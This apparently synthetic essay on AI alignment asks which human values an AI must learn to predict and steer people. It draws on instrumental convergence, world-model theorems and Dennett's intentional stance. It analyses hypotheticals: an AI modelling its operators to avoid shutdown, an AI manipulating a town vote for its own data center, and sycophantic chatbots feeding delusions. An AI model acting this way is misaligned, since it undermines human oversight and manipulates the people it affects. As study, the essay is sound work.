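# How much of human values an AI must learn in order to predict and steer people

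## What it would mean for an AI to know what people value

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people want and keep doing it as they become more capable. Much of its literature concerns superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. A common view in the field is that a superintelligence would know exactly what people want, perhaps better than they know it themselves, but might not care.

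The claim that an AI would know what people value entered the debate as a concession to skeptics of AI risk. The skeptics had argued that a machine that took "make people happy" as an instruction to drug everyone would not be intelligent enough to threaten anyone, and that a dangerously intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant. Those who worried about AI agreed that it would understand, but replied that it would carry on anyway, because understanding what someone meant gives a machine no reason to do it. That reply works just as well if the AI understands people only moderately, so neither side had much reason to ask how well it would understand them.

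Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, still concedes that a superintelligence could understand and predict human values. In May 2024 he added a note to his essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* because readers had taken it as proof that he once expected superintelligences to struggle with this. He called that reading obviously false, since the essay is about how much it takes to specify what an AI should want, not what an AI could predict. He and Nate Soares make the same claim on the *Orthogonality* page of the companion website to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI could "ace a written exam on ethics" and predict exactly what a person will find funny, without morality or humor influencing what it does.

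### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the case for the claim runs roughly like this:

1. Nearly any goal gives a capable agent the same intermediate goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. An AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi still does better if it keeps running, keeps its goal intact and gathers computers and energy.
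2. People bear on all of those. Bostrom notes that they might be threats and are certainly physical resources. Yudkowsky and Soares add, on the site's *Instrumental Convergence* page, that people might build a rival superintelligence, on a schedule the first one does not control.
3. So an agent that foresees what people will do gets more of what it is after. It needs to know, for instance, which of its actions would alarm its operators enough to make them shut it down.
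4. People act on what they believe and want. The efficient way to predict them is therefore to work out their beliefs and wants.
5. A superintelligence is very good at whatever pays. So it would know what people want, and know it extremely well.

The first three steps seem fairly secure for an agent surrounded by people who can still interfere with it. (An agent already beyond their reach would have less use for predicting them.) The fourth is less certain, since an agent might predict people fairly well from statistical regularities without any concept of wanting. Even if step 4 holds, it covers only the wants that drive behavior, because those are the ones that help with prediction. By step 5, "what people want" usually also includes what they really meant, what they would say if they saw the consequences, and what is good by their own lights. The earlier steps don't justify these additions.

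### Knowing a value and being moved by it

An agent knows a person's value if it can reliably tell, over a wide range of cases, which outcomes that value favors. The agent is motivated by the value if this judgment changes what it does even when nothing else depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with the example of making tiny titanium cubes. Someone who desperately needs money could become very good at making the cubes without caring about them. Another mind could run the same calculations but have them directly drive its actions, so that it pursued cubes for their own sake. This second mind could also calculate which action is morally best while acting only on its calculations about cubes.

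An *instrumentally motivated predictor* has the same structure. It models people only because doing so helps it reach goals that are not about their good. A poker player who reads fear in an opponent's face is such a predictor during the hand. The player wants to understand the fear accurately but does not want to relieve it.

People can know about a value without being motivated by it. Yudkowsky and Soares observe in *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?* that reciting ethics lectures to a serial killer achieves nothing if morality and empathy do not motivate him, and that people who study evolutionary biology do not then devote their lives to donating to sperm and egg banks. Their *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025, gives chatbots as a machine example and collects press reports of users whose delusions chatbots had encouraged. ChatGPT would readily agree that one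 should not push people toward psychosis, and could describe how to avoid it, yet it told people who were losing their grip on reality that they were brilliant. One man, Allan Brooks, got out of his delusion partly by showing the first chatbot's claims to a second, which quickly called them ungrounded. *New York Times* reporters then found that the second chatbot could also start encouraging delusions.

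Yudkowsky and Soares take this as a case of knowing better and not caring, but another reading fits about as well. A model may be able to give the right answer when asked directly, yet fail to use it deep in a conversation where nobody asks. The second chatbot's history suggests this, because it judged the material well when it saw it fresh and badly after a long exchange. If so, the problem was partly a lack of knowledge, or at least a failure to apply knowledge when it was needed.

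Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone can fully know what is right without being moved by it. David Hume thought that belief cannot motivate action without desire. Others hold that anyone who fully grasps a moral fact is thereby moved by it. Bostrom argues that his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, holds even if Hume was wrong. One of his defenses is that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack whatever faculty a full comprehension of moral facts requires. This protects the thesis, but it means that such an AI would fail to care because it did not fully understand moral facts. The claim that a superintelligence would know everything about our values and remain unmoved therefore depends on Hume's view, or something close to it.

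### Five things to know about a voter

Two people can agree that an AI would know "what people want" and mean quite different things by it. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI with a faint preference for "free people getting what they want", and list ways it might interpret the phrase. It might grant any wish, including the first wish for humanity to be destroyed. It might satisfy all our apparent preferences, including spite and vengeance as well as love. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, however much people outgrew them. They argue that very few kinds of caring would turn out well. Claims about an AI's knowledge are ambiguous in the same way, because it could know what people want in one of these senses and not in another.

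Suppose a town is about to vote on whether to sell its park. A developer has offered four million dollars, and the council promises to use the money to cut property taxes. One of the voters, Ruth, is sixty and walks her dog there most mornings. An AI is backing the developer because it needs the land for a data center. It is indifferent to the park and to Ruth.

The AI might know Ruth's *policy*, which is a full account of what she does in each situation, without the reasons. By default she votes against the sale, but she votes for it if her daughter asks her to, and she stays home if it rains hard. With enough of this information about a few thousand residents, the AI could predict the result of the vote.

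It might also know her *biases*, the regular ways her choices fail to get her what she wants. Ruth judges every offer against the first price she heard, and on a long ballot she tends to favor the first option. Researchers who build formal models of behavior often divide a person into a *reward function*, a numerical statement of what she wants, and a *planner*, the process that turns what she wants into what she does, biases included. An agent can know the flaws in someone's planner without having them. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, an essay on language models, gives the example of an actress who knows you well enough to play your mistakes. She has to work out which errors you will make, but she can get them right without being as error-prone as you are.

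Ruth's *current preferences* are what she wants now, before any further information or reflection. She would like a lower tax bill and somewhere to walk the dog, and the walks matter slightly more to her. Her vote can go against these preferences. If she votes yes only because of the order of the ballot, she has voted for something she did not want, and an AI that knew only her policy could not describe what went wrong.

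People disagree about whether a ranking of options captures what Ruth cares about. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences miss the "thick semantic content" of human values. Philosophers call a concept thick when it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" and "loyal" do. Suppose Ruth sees the sale as a betrayal of the family that gave the land to the town in 1931. A ranking that puts "keep the park" above "sell the park" leaves that out, and someone trying to predict how she would react to a lease, or to the sale of one corner, would need to know it.

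Nobody has told the voters that the park soaks up rainwater that would otherwise run into the streets below. The developer's engineers have written a report predicting that those streets will flood about once a decade after the developer builds. Ruth's sister lives on one of them. Ruth has never thought about drainage, so she has no current preference about it, but she would be furious if she read the report. This is an *informed objection*, meaning one that a person would make on learning a fact now hidden from them. To know of Ruth's objection, an AI would have to know the fact, that she is unaware of it, and how she would react to it.

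People have an enormous number of such objections and voice almost none of them. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky imagines someone in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building, and who has a device that brings about any outcome they specify. They ask for their mother to be as far as possible from the building's center, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky. No one thinks to rule this out in advance, just as Ruth would never think to tell the council that she opposes flooding her sister's kitchen.

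The last kind is *idealized values*, which are what Ruth would value after learning more and reflecting well. After years of thought and long talks with people who will grow up in the town after her, she might conclude that no one generation has the right to sell the park, or that loyalty to a gift from 1931 had kept her from seeing how much the tax cut meant to her poorer neighbors. Yudkowsky and Soares mean something like this when they mention what people would be trying to do if they were wiser, knew more and were closer to the people they wish to be. Philosophers disagree about what reflecting well consists of and whether it would lead to one answer.

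In principle, these five overlap. If Ruth's policy covers every situation, it includes those in which someone hands her the engineers' report or she thinks about the park for ten years. Anyone with the complete policy could look up her informed objections, and perhaps some of what she would conclude on reflection. But a forecaster needs only the part that covers situations it expects to encounter or might want to bring about. If Ruth never sees the report and never spends ten years thinking about the park, she won't act on those objections or conclusions, and leaving them out won't make a forecast of her vote less accurate.

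### Which of the five pays

*Capability pressure* is whatever rewards an AI for being more effective. It has two sources, which can reward different things. One is the training process. A company that grades a chatbot on questions about ethics rewards knowledge of ethics, whether or not the chatbot has any use for it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that language models also have to learn early on what people mean by words like "honesty". Researchers now disagree about whether such models already provide a usable function for human values. The other source is the agent's pursuit of its own goals, which rewards the AI behind the developer for learning whatever helps to win the vote.

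For the second source, Bostrom gives a standard measure of what a piece of information is worth, which is the expected value of acting optimally with it minus the expected value of acting optimally without it. Suppose the AI can send the voters one leaflet, either about taxes or about the jobs that a data center would bring, and thinks they are equally likely to care more about either one. The right leaflet wins the vote with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.4. If the AI guesses, it wins with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. If it knows what the voters currently prefer, it wins with probability 0.8, so the knowledge is worth a 0.2 increase in the probability of winning. By the same definition, information that an agent knows will never affect its decisions is worth zero. Knowing what the voters would come to value after decades of reflection is therefore worth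 zero here, unless it tells the AI something new about which leaflet to send.

Knowledge also takes time, effort and storage. Bostrom says there is no general reason to expect an agent to seek forms of cognitive enhancement that are useless to it, and that an agent might prefer to know less if knowing more takes a lot of resources. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He notes that this reasoning assumes the agent does not value knowledge for its own sake. An AI that valued understanding people for its own sake might study Ruth's deepest values even if it had no use for them, but high intelligence does not guarantee that an AI would value this.

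A defender of the original claim can make the weaker claim that a superintelligence *could* work out all five, however many it has worked out so far. This is *knowledge on demand*, which an agent does not store but could work out if it had a reason to. For example, an AI might well get full marks on the ethics exam, but the exam gives it a reason to work out the answers, and the vote on the park may not. The AI might be able to work out what Ruth would think of the flooding and still not have considered it by the day the town sells.

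The question is which of these five things capability pressure rewards an AI for learning: the policy, the biases, the current preferences, the informed objections or the idealized values. An AI that mispredicted Ruth's vote would face a penalty when the town counted the ballots. It is much less obvious what penalty it would face for being wrong about what she would have come to value.

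## What an agent's goals require it to model about people

In the leaflet example, the AI weighed up a single fact about the voters. Agents collect such facts together, because they need a *world model*, a way of predicting how their surroundings, including people, will respond to what they do. No agent can model everything, so its goals determine which details it has a reason to include.

Work on value equivalence shows how much an agent can leave out of its model without doing any worse. A separate group of theorems shows how much an agent must have learned if it does well across a wide enough range of tasks. The two sets of results agree on most of what matters for human motives, though they sound opposed.

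### When two accounts of a person are interchangeable

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that an agent should judge a model only by the uses it will make of it. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much payoff as it can. The agent has a plan, which is its rule for choosing actions. (They call this a policy, but "plan" keeps it apart from a person's policy.) It also has a value function, v, which estimates how much each situation is worth to it from then on. To update the estimate for a situation s, the agent looks one step ahead:

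T_π v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ]

Here π is the plan, a is the action it picks, r is the immediate payoff, s′ is the situation that follows, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later payoffs count slightly less. E is the average over everything that might happen. The agent's model supplies the payoffs and the probabilities of what follows. If the true model gives the update T and a simplified model gives the update T̃, the two are *value equivalent* for a set of plans Π and a set of value functions V when

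T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in V.

The models can disagree about anything else.

Suppose a customer refuses a software subscription that would earn the seller $100 in profit. She may find it too expensive, or she may not trust the company to let her cancel. The seller can repeat the offer or move on to the next customer, who is worth $20 on average. Under either explanation, the first customer would accept a repeated offer with probability 0.1. With γ = 1, repeating the offer is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = $10, less than the $20 from moving on. The two explanations are value equivalent for this seller, who moves on and doesn't need to know which is true.

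Suppose the seller can now also cut the price by $30. If price was the problem, the buyer accepts with probability 0.6, so the cut is worth 0.6 × 70 = $42. If trust was the problem, she still accepts with probability only 0.1, and the cut is worth $7. A seller who thinks the two reasons equally likely and can't find out more should cut the price, for an expected 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 7 = $24.50. A seller who knew her reason would cut the price if the problem was price and move on, which is worth $20, if it was trust, for an expected 0.5 × 42 + 0.5 × 20 = $31. The new option alone raises the value of knowing her reason from nothing to $6.50.

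Knowing her reason can be worth more when the seller has more options. Suppose the seller can also guarantee easy cancellation, which costs $30 per sale and works with probability 0.6 if trust was the problem and 0.1 if price was. Knowing her reason is then worth $17.50. Even so, the seller has learned only which concession is more likely to win her over. The seller doesn't need to know whether her distrust comes from her own experience or a friend's story. Nor does the seller need to know whether she will be glad of the subscription in a year, unless regret would lead her to ask for a refund or leave a bad review.

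As an agent considers more plans and value functions, the set of models that will serve it shrinks. Grimm and colleagues prove that in a finite world, only the true model is left once the plans cover every action and there are as many independent value functions as situations. In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) then show that an agent with one fixed payoff needs only a model that gives the right long-run value for each plan. Many different models can do that, even for every possible plan, and planning with any of them leads to an optimal choice. If part of a situation never affects the value of any plan, like the background of an image, the model can have that part behave in any way. For most sellers, what a customer will think of the purchase at the end of her life has no such effect, so their models of her don't need to predict it.

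These results concern what an agent can leave out of its model, though it might still learn more than it needs. Grimm and colleagues tested the idea on small problems, such as finding a way through four rooms, by comparing value-equivalent models with models fitted to predict every change in the environment. The value-equivalent models led to better plans, especially when the models had little capacity. A superintelligence would presumably have plenty of capacity, so it would have less reason to leave out details about people, but having room for extra details wouldn't make them useful.

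### What a flexible agent must have learned

The seller has only one goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it can pursue many. They assume a world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent can see the current state completely, can get from any state to any other, and does not choose at random. It receives goals with up to n steps, and achieves each with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible probability of success. They prove that its choices then determine the probability P of every transition, with an error of at most

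√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose an AI can send a resident the same letter repeatedly, and he signs a petition each time with some fixed probability. The AI's goal is to send n letters and get either at most k signatures or more than k, and its first action commits it to one of these outcomes. A competent agent commits to the likelier one. As k rises, its choice switches near the median number of signatures, and an observer can work out the probability that he signs from the switching point. An agent that lacked this information would too often commit to the less likely outcome.

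The formula also shows how precise the agent's information has to be. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points if the resident signs half the time. If there is a 1 percent chance that a letter makes him furious, the error can be as large as 1.5 points, which is more than the probability itself. Under the theorem, a competent agent could therefore treat his fury as impossible. If his fury would ruin the agent's plans, its own goals would give it a separate reason to learn about the risk. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no such model, because it can do perfectly well by knowing which action is most likely to work without knowing how likely that is.

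Their experiments suggest that the result doesn't require an agent to be competent at every goal. They trained agents in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions, and every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as agents handled deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem gives.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study an agent whose goal stays fixed while the world changes. The agent makes a single decision in a world described by a causal network, which records which variables affect which and how strongly. They alter variables directly and tell the agent what has changed. They prove that, except in some finely balanced cases, an agent that chooses optimally under all such changes must have learned the causal network for every variable that directly or indirectly affects its payoff. If the agent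 falls slightly short of the best payoff, the errors in the network it has learned grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missing. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions without experimenting on them, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

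The seller could face similar shifts if a recession left customers with less money, or if a newspaper reported that the company ignores cancellation requests. Past sales figures alone would not show how to respond to either. To respond well without trial and error, the seller has to know how income and trust each affect buying. The formal work supports modeling motives in this case, because motives are among the causes of what people do, and an agent that knows the causes can adapt when circumstances change.

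The original theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its payoff, so it does not cover persuasion. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, prove a version for agents whose actions do change their environment, so the result can apply to an AI that influences people's opinions as well as predicting them.

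### How far this reaches into a person

These theorems require an accurate model because they assume goals or shifts that together test every relevant part of the world. Value equivalence also requires one if the agent uses its model for a wide enough range of purposes. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, including Richens, 2026) assumes a limited set of goals and proves that an agent able to achieve them must have a *partial* world model, covering the situations and actions that serve those goals. How much an AI must learn about people therefore depends on how many different things it will need from them, and in how wide a range of circumstances.

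In the park example, Ruth's feeling that the sale betrays the family who gave the land affects the AI's payoff if it affects her vote. Whether she has read the engineers' report is also a variable, and a leak would be a shift, so an agent that is ready for every shift must know how she would react to the flooding. Ten years of reflection could also count as a shift. The causal theorem therefore supports much of the original claim, but only because it assumes the agent can handle *every* shift. If the vote is in three weeks, the AI has a reason to prepare for a leak but not for what Ruth would conclude after ten years.

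The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of the world, but no agent can see a customer's motives or trust. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden worlds and to agents that randomize, and shows that it holds even for agents competent at far fewer goals. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) points out that this extension still defines goals over things the agent can fully observe, and asks what an agent must keep in memory when it can't see everything.

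Suppose two customers behave identically today, but one complained last month about a charge she couldn't cancel. A seller must bet on whether each will renew, and the probability is 0.75 for one and 0.25 for the other. If the seller remembers nothing that distinguishes them, he will win half his bets on average, a third less than the achievable 75 percent. Nayebi proves more generally that an agent with low average losses must remember whatever distinguishes histories that call for opposite, confident bets. Here, the seller must store something that serves the same function as "she doesn't trust us", even if he labels it differently.

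Nayebi's results also show that an agent never has to remember distinctions that its goals don't test. It can even bet perfectly without knowing exact probabilities, because it should bet on renewal whether a customer renews with probability 0.6 or 0.9. The agent needs the actual probability only if it must compare the customer with alternatives at many different odds, as the seller would if the value of the next customer varied from day to day.

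A further limit concerns informed objections. Suppose half the voters would oppose the park sale if everyone read the engineers' report, and half would oppose it if no one did. An agent could know both figures exactly without knowing whether the report changes anyone's mind. It might change no votes, or it might flip every vote, with equal numbers switching each way. Nayebi proves that knowing the effects of each action does not in general settle such questions, including whether Ruth, who voted yes, would have voted no if she had read the report, except where chance plays no part. An AI whose only goal is to win the vote does not need to answer these questions, because the totals are enough.

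All of this concerns what people do under various conditions. Even a complete record of their behavior is not enough to determine what they want.

### What training rewards and what an agent finds out for itself

A language model acquires most of its knowledge of people in a different way. Its developers first train it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human text. This training rewards correct predictions whether or not anyone has a use for them. Suppose the model gives the word "betrayal" a probability of 0.01 in a letter to a newspaper about the park. After learning more about how people regard gifts to their town, it gives the word a probability of 0.04. If "betrayal" is the next word, the model's penalty falls by log₂(0.04/0.01) = 2 bits. A fourfold increase in the probability of the correct word in a recipe would lower the penalty by the same amount.

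People write down moral arguments, confessions and second thoughts about decisions they made years ago. Training a model on this text therefore rewards some knowledge of what people conclude when they reflect, which an agent whose goal is to sell things would have no reason to learn. But this is knowledge of what people wrote, and those who write about their reflections may be atypical or may have reflected poorly. How accurately current models predict people has to be tested by experiment.

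Grimm and colleagues (2020) similarly contrast fitting a world model to data with fitting it to the agent's purposes. The usual method makes the observed data as probable as possible, as next-word prediction does, regardless of how the agent will use the model. They prove that this method can miss a model that would have been exactly right for the agent's purposes, because it spreads limited capacity over everything there is to predict. So broad training can give an agent knowledge that none of its goals require, and can also leave gaps where it needs to be accurate.

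An agent that investigates people for its own purposes has a reason to stop when learning more would take more resources than it would bring in. If the price cut is the seller's only option, learning why one customer refused is worth up to $6.50, so a $10 survey is a waste of money. If the same unknown reason lay behind a thousand refusals, the survey would be worth up to $6,500. An AI that deals with millions of people and can investigate them using few resources would have reason to understand them in far more detail than any human seller does. But scale only multiplies a fact's value per person, so a fact with no value per person would not be worth learning at any scale.

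An agent will rarely be certain that a fact is useless, because it may get new options later. Suppose the seller can't cut prices today but has a one-in-ten chance of being able to tomorrow. Knowing the customer's reason in advance is worth $0.65. If the seller can learn the reason just as easily tomorrow, it does better to wait until it knows whether it can cut prices.

### Knowledge on demand

An AI could work out much of its knowledge of people when needed, just as most people can work out 17 × 24 without having memorized the answer. If it knows where Ruth's sister lives and how people feel about floods in their relatives' kitchens, it can quickly work out Ruth's objection once it considers the question.

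The world-model theorems don't distinguish an agent that has stored its answers from one that works out each answer when it receives the task. As *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) notes, they recover the model from what the agent does when given one task after another. Both kinds of agent would pass equally easily. Richens and colleagues claim that the agent's behavior encodes a model, but make no claim about how the agent uses it or what the agent "knows" in a deeper sense.

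The proof does rule out gathering evidence before acting, because the agent's first action commits it to a bet. Whether an AI can work out something about people when it needs to often depends on whether the evidence is already available. Ruth's reaction to the flooding probably follows from facts the AI has. But what she would think after ten years of talking with younger neighbors may depend on conversations that never took place, and in that case it is much bolder to claim that the AI could work it out if it wanted to.

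The agent also has to consult what it knows at the right time. In the robotics system that Khetarpal and colleagues built, a language model has broad knowledge of how objects behave, but the robot consults it only about actions that could serve a current aim, such as picking up a block within reach. In tabletop tasks, this narrowed the search and earned higher rewards than using a full world model. In a block-stacking task, they replaced the language model with a perfect simulator and introduced errors into the step that selects which actions to consider. With a fixed budget for search, those errors led to catastrophic failures, even though the simulator would have correctly predicted the result of any action the robot checked. The AI behind the developer could miss Ruth's objection in the same way, if it never suspects that drainage could lose it votes.

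## Whether predicting people requires attributing desires to them

The argument that a superintelligence would know what people want has a doubtful fourth step, that the efficient way to predict people is to work out what they believe and want. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the best-known defense of this step in *True Believers* (1981), where he argues that people predict each other this way almost all the time and that it works very well. He also thinks that having beliefs and desires is just being something whose behavior this method reliably predicts.

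### Three ways to predict the same thing

Dennett distinguishes three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does with a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but predicting what the clock will do when pumped full of liquid helium requires the physical stance. Someone taking the *intentional stance* treats the thing as a rational agent and predicts that it will do whatever best serves its desires given its beliefs. Most people would play against a chess computer this way.

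To use the intentional stance on a person, you first work out what she believes. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit her with every truth that is relevant to her interests and available from her experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from someone she had reason to trust. Next you work out what she wants, and Dennett's rule is to attribute "the desires the system ought to have." Finally, you ask what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. You assume perfect rationality at first and revise downward when circumstances require it.

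These predictions are rough. Dennett admits that the method can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, though you might be very confident that she won't buy utilities today. In a typical chess position, it narrows the many legal moves to perhaps half a dozen with any merit.

### The Martian and the bottle of wine

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected by imagining Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the motions of particles. They could work out the closing figure of the Dow Jones days in advance without ever thinking of anyone as buying or selling. They would see us as engineers see thermostats. We would then seem to have beliefs and desires only from the point of view of observers who aren't clever enough to predict us without them.

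Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real pattern, one that exists whether or not anyone looks for it. They might predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dials in an order for 500 shares of General Motors, but not see that he could have placed the same order with many other finger movements, or that a different broker could have placed it, with about the same effect on the market.

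He illustrates the pattern with a contest. An Earthling and a Martian both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks the caller whether he is coming home early and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine on the way and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle of wine. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after an immense calculation that has to include, for example, the car slowing at an intersection five miles away, where it would otherwise have hit another vehicle. The Earthling knows nothing about the intersection, so his success looks like magic to the Martian.

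Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. The Martian is competing with the Earthling, so it must already think of him as someone who believes his prediction and wants to win. Dennett concludes that intelligent beings can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves and others they communicate with. When he gave the paper in Oxford, an audience member objected that the Martian could also use physics to predict what the Earthling would say. Dennett agreed, but answered that the Martian would still be baffled that the Earthling's prediction was right when he had so little information.

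This is a good answer to Nozick's question of whether beliefs and desires are real, but it doesn't show that a predictor has to use them. The Martian correctly predicts the car, the passengers and the wine, and its predictions are no less accurate because it can't understand a rival's success.

With unlimited computing power, the Martian could steer people as well as predict them without considering what they want. Suppose it wants no wine to reach the house. The Earthling can see that closing one road won't help, because Mr. Gardner will take another, but that a message saying the boss doesn't drink probably will. As Dennett observes, patterns of belief and desire persist through many physical disturbances. The Martian could find the same message by calculating what would follow from every possible interference.

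### What limits on computation add

No actual AI will have unlimited computing power. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives an account of patterns that makes it easier to see how much computation prediction takes. A picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits to send dot by dot. If the picture is five black bars on a white background, apart from nine stray dots, you could instead send a brief description of the bars and the positions of the nine stray dots, which take 10 bits each, or 90 bits in total. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. If you flip half of the dots at random, the bars are no longer real in this sense, because listing the exceptions takes at least as many bits as the description saves.

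Dennett also uses the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule about how many of their neighbors are on. In principle, someone could build a computer on this grid, using around ten trillion cells, and have it play chess. You could predict its next move by applying the rule to every cell for a few hundred thousand rounds, which is very roughly 10¹⁸ updates. Or you could ask what a good move for White would be, which will sometimes give the wrong answer but can be done in your head. Dennett says this kind of shortcut saves just as much work with people. It is easy to predict that someone will duck if you throw a brick at him, but it will never be feasible to predict this by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles.

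A real predictor therefore needs a shortcut, but that doesn't mean the shortcut has to be attributing beliefs and desires. In 1981 Dennett allowed that people might someday have other strategies, and said only that this is the one we all know now. The philosopher Paul Churchland expects neuroscience to find a much better pattern. Dennett doubts that anyone would use it, because a description that captured more of what the brain does would also be far more cumbersome. He compares two people who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. One uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while the other uses a complicated pattern and makes fewer. Both get rich, and which method is better depends on how much calculation each person can do and how dangerous mistakes are.

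A superintelligence could do much more calculation than people can. It might still think in terms of beliefs and desires, since they summarize so much about a person, but it would have less reason to rely on them alone. It could add details that people treat as noise, such as how badly someone slept or which word in a question makes them hesitate. Limits on computation therefore make it likely that an AI would use something like desires to predict people, but they don't guarantee that its most accurate predictions would come from knowing those desires better.

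### Which desires the method delivers

An AI that uses the intentional stance would attribute ordinary desires to everyone by default. Dennett lists survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. The AI would derive other desires from these by assuming that people want whatever they believe is good for them and whatever they believe is the best means to something else they want. It would need a special explanation to attribute a strange or self-destructive desire, as it would for a false belief.

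The other main source of evidence about what people want is what they say. Nobody could guess from the basic list that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelet with French bread and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but she can say so. Dennett warns that language also makes desires look more precise than they were. He imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and hears the waiter reply, "Yes sir. How many?" People often have to give answers more precise than their desires, and once they have answered, they have a reason to want exactly what they asked for. If a pollster asks Ruth how large a tax cut would make up for losing the park, she may say $300. An AI that recorded this as what she had wanted all along would be partly recording an effect of the question.

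An AI could make a fair guess at Ruth's current preferences from her ordinary desires and what she has said about her dog. It could also use the rule about beliefs to work out some of her informed objections, such as the one about flooding, if it imagined her reading the engineers' report.

Her idealized values are harder to infer, because the method takes desires as given and predicts what a person will do about them, whereas ten years of reflection might change the desires themselves. The predictor starts by assuming perfect rationality, which for Dennett includes believing everything that follows from one's beliefs and never contradicting oneself. An AI could use this assumption to notice that Ruth's loyalty to a gift from 1931 conflicts with her concern for her poorer neighbors, but it couldn't work out from the assumption which she would give up.

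### Whether "ought" brings in more

One could still argue from the word "ought" in Dennett's rule that prediction requires deep knowledge of values. If a predictor has to ask which desires a person ought to have, it needs some idea of what is reasonable to want. A very good predictor would need a very good idea of this, which sounds close to knowing what people would want on reflection.

But this "ought" requires very little. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes a fuller version of the rule, on which a creature ought to have the desires that suit its biological needs and the practical means of meeting them. The examples include food, security and health, but also sex, wealth, power and influence. A predictor could know that people want all of these without any view on how much power it is good for a person to want.

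Stich doubts that "ought" has a clear meaning here. He asks whether he, or a frog, ought to want to father as many offspring as possible. If "ought" means whatever natural selection favors, applying the rule requires a detailed study of the creature's body, surroundings and history, so the method is no longer convenient. Natural selection also doesn't reliably produce rational creatures. An animal that falls ill once and then avoids every food resembling the one it ate will hold many false beliefs about what is poisonous, and may live longer because of them.

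His more damaging point for prediction is that people often want things they ought not to want. He describes a man allergic to chocolate who knows that one taste will give him a week of painful hives. The man stares at a chocolate bar by the checkout for a minute, buys it and gobbles it down. A predictor that attributed to him only the desires he ought to have would expect him to leave it on the shelf. To predict him correctly, it would have to attribute the craving he actually has, and the same is true wherever people's actual desires differ from reasonable ones.

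Mistakes in reasoning cause a similar problem. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, Stich assumes that the boy is bad at sums, not that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat. Dennett replies, in a passage Stich quotes, that people do learn about such mistakes from experience, but add this knowledge to a basic framework of rationality. Stich thinks the framework is unnecessary, because we understand others by comparing them with ourselves, and we know that we make mistakes in arithmetic too.

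If Stich is right, it matters whether the predictor is human. A person can find the boy's mistake unsurprising because she remembers making similar ones. An AI whose errors were very different could not rely on that comparison, and would have to learn from evidence how people make mistakes. It would need to know how people's desires and biases lead to their actions, as well as what they desire.

Sometimes there may be nothing definite for it to learn. Dennett accepts that when people deceive themselves or seem to believe contradictory things, there can be "no fact of the matter" about exactly which beliefs and desires they have. In 1981 he thought that radically different but equally good interpretations were a practically negligible worry for creatures as complex as humans. Ten years later he took the possibility more seriously. In *Real Patterns*, Brown and Jones have each worked out an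 interpretation of a woman named Ella. They agree about most things, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. If she does, Jones can treat it as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Provided that they do equally well over the long run, Dennett sees no deeper fact that makes one of them right about what Ella really wanted. (Formal models of behavior face a related problem, because different desires can fit the same choices.)

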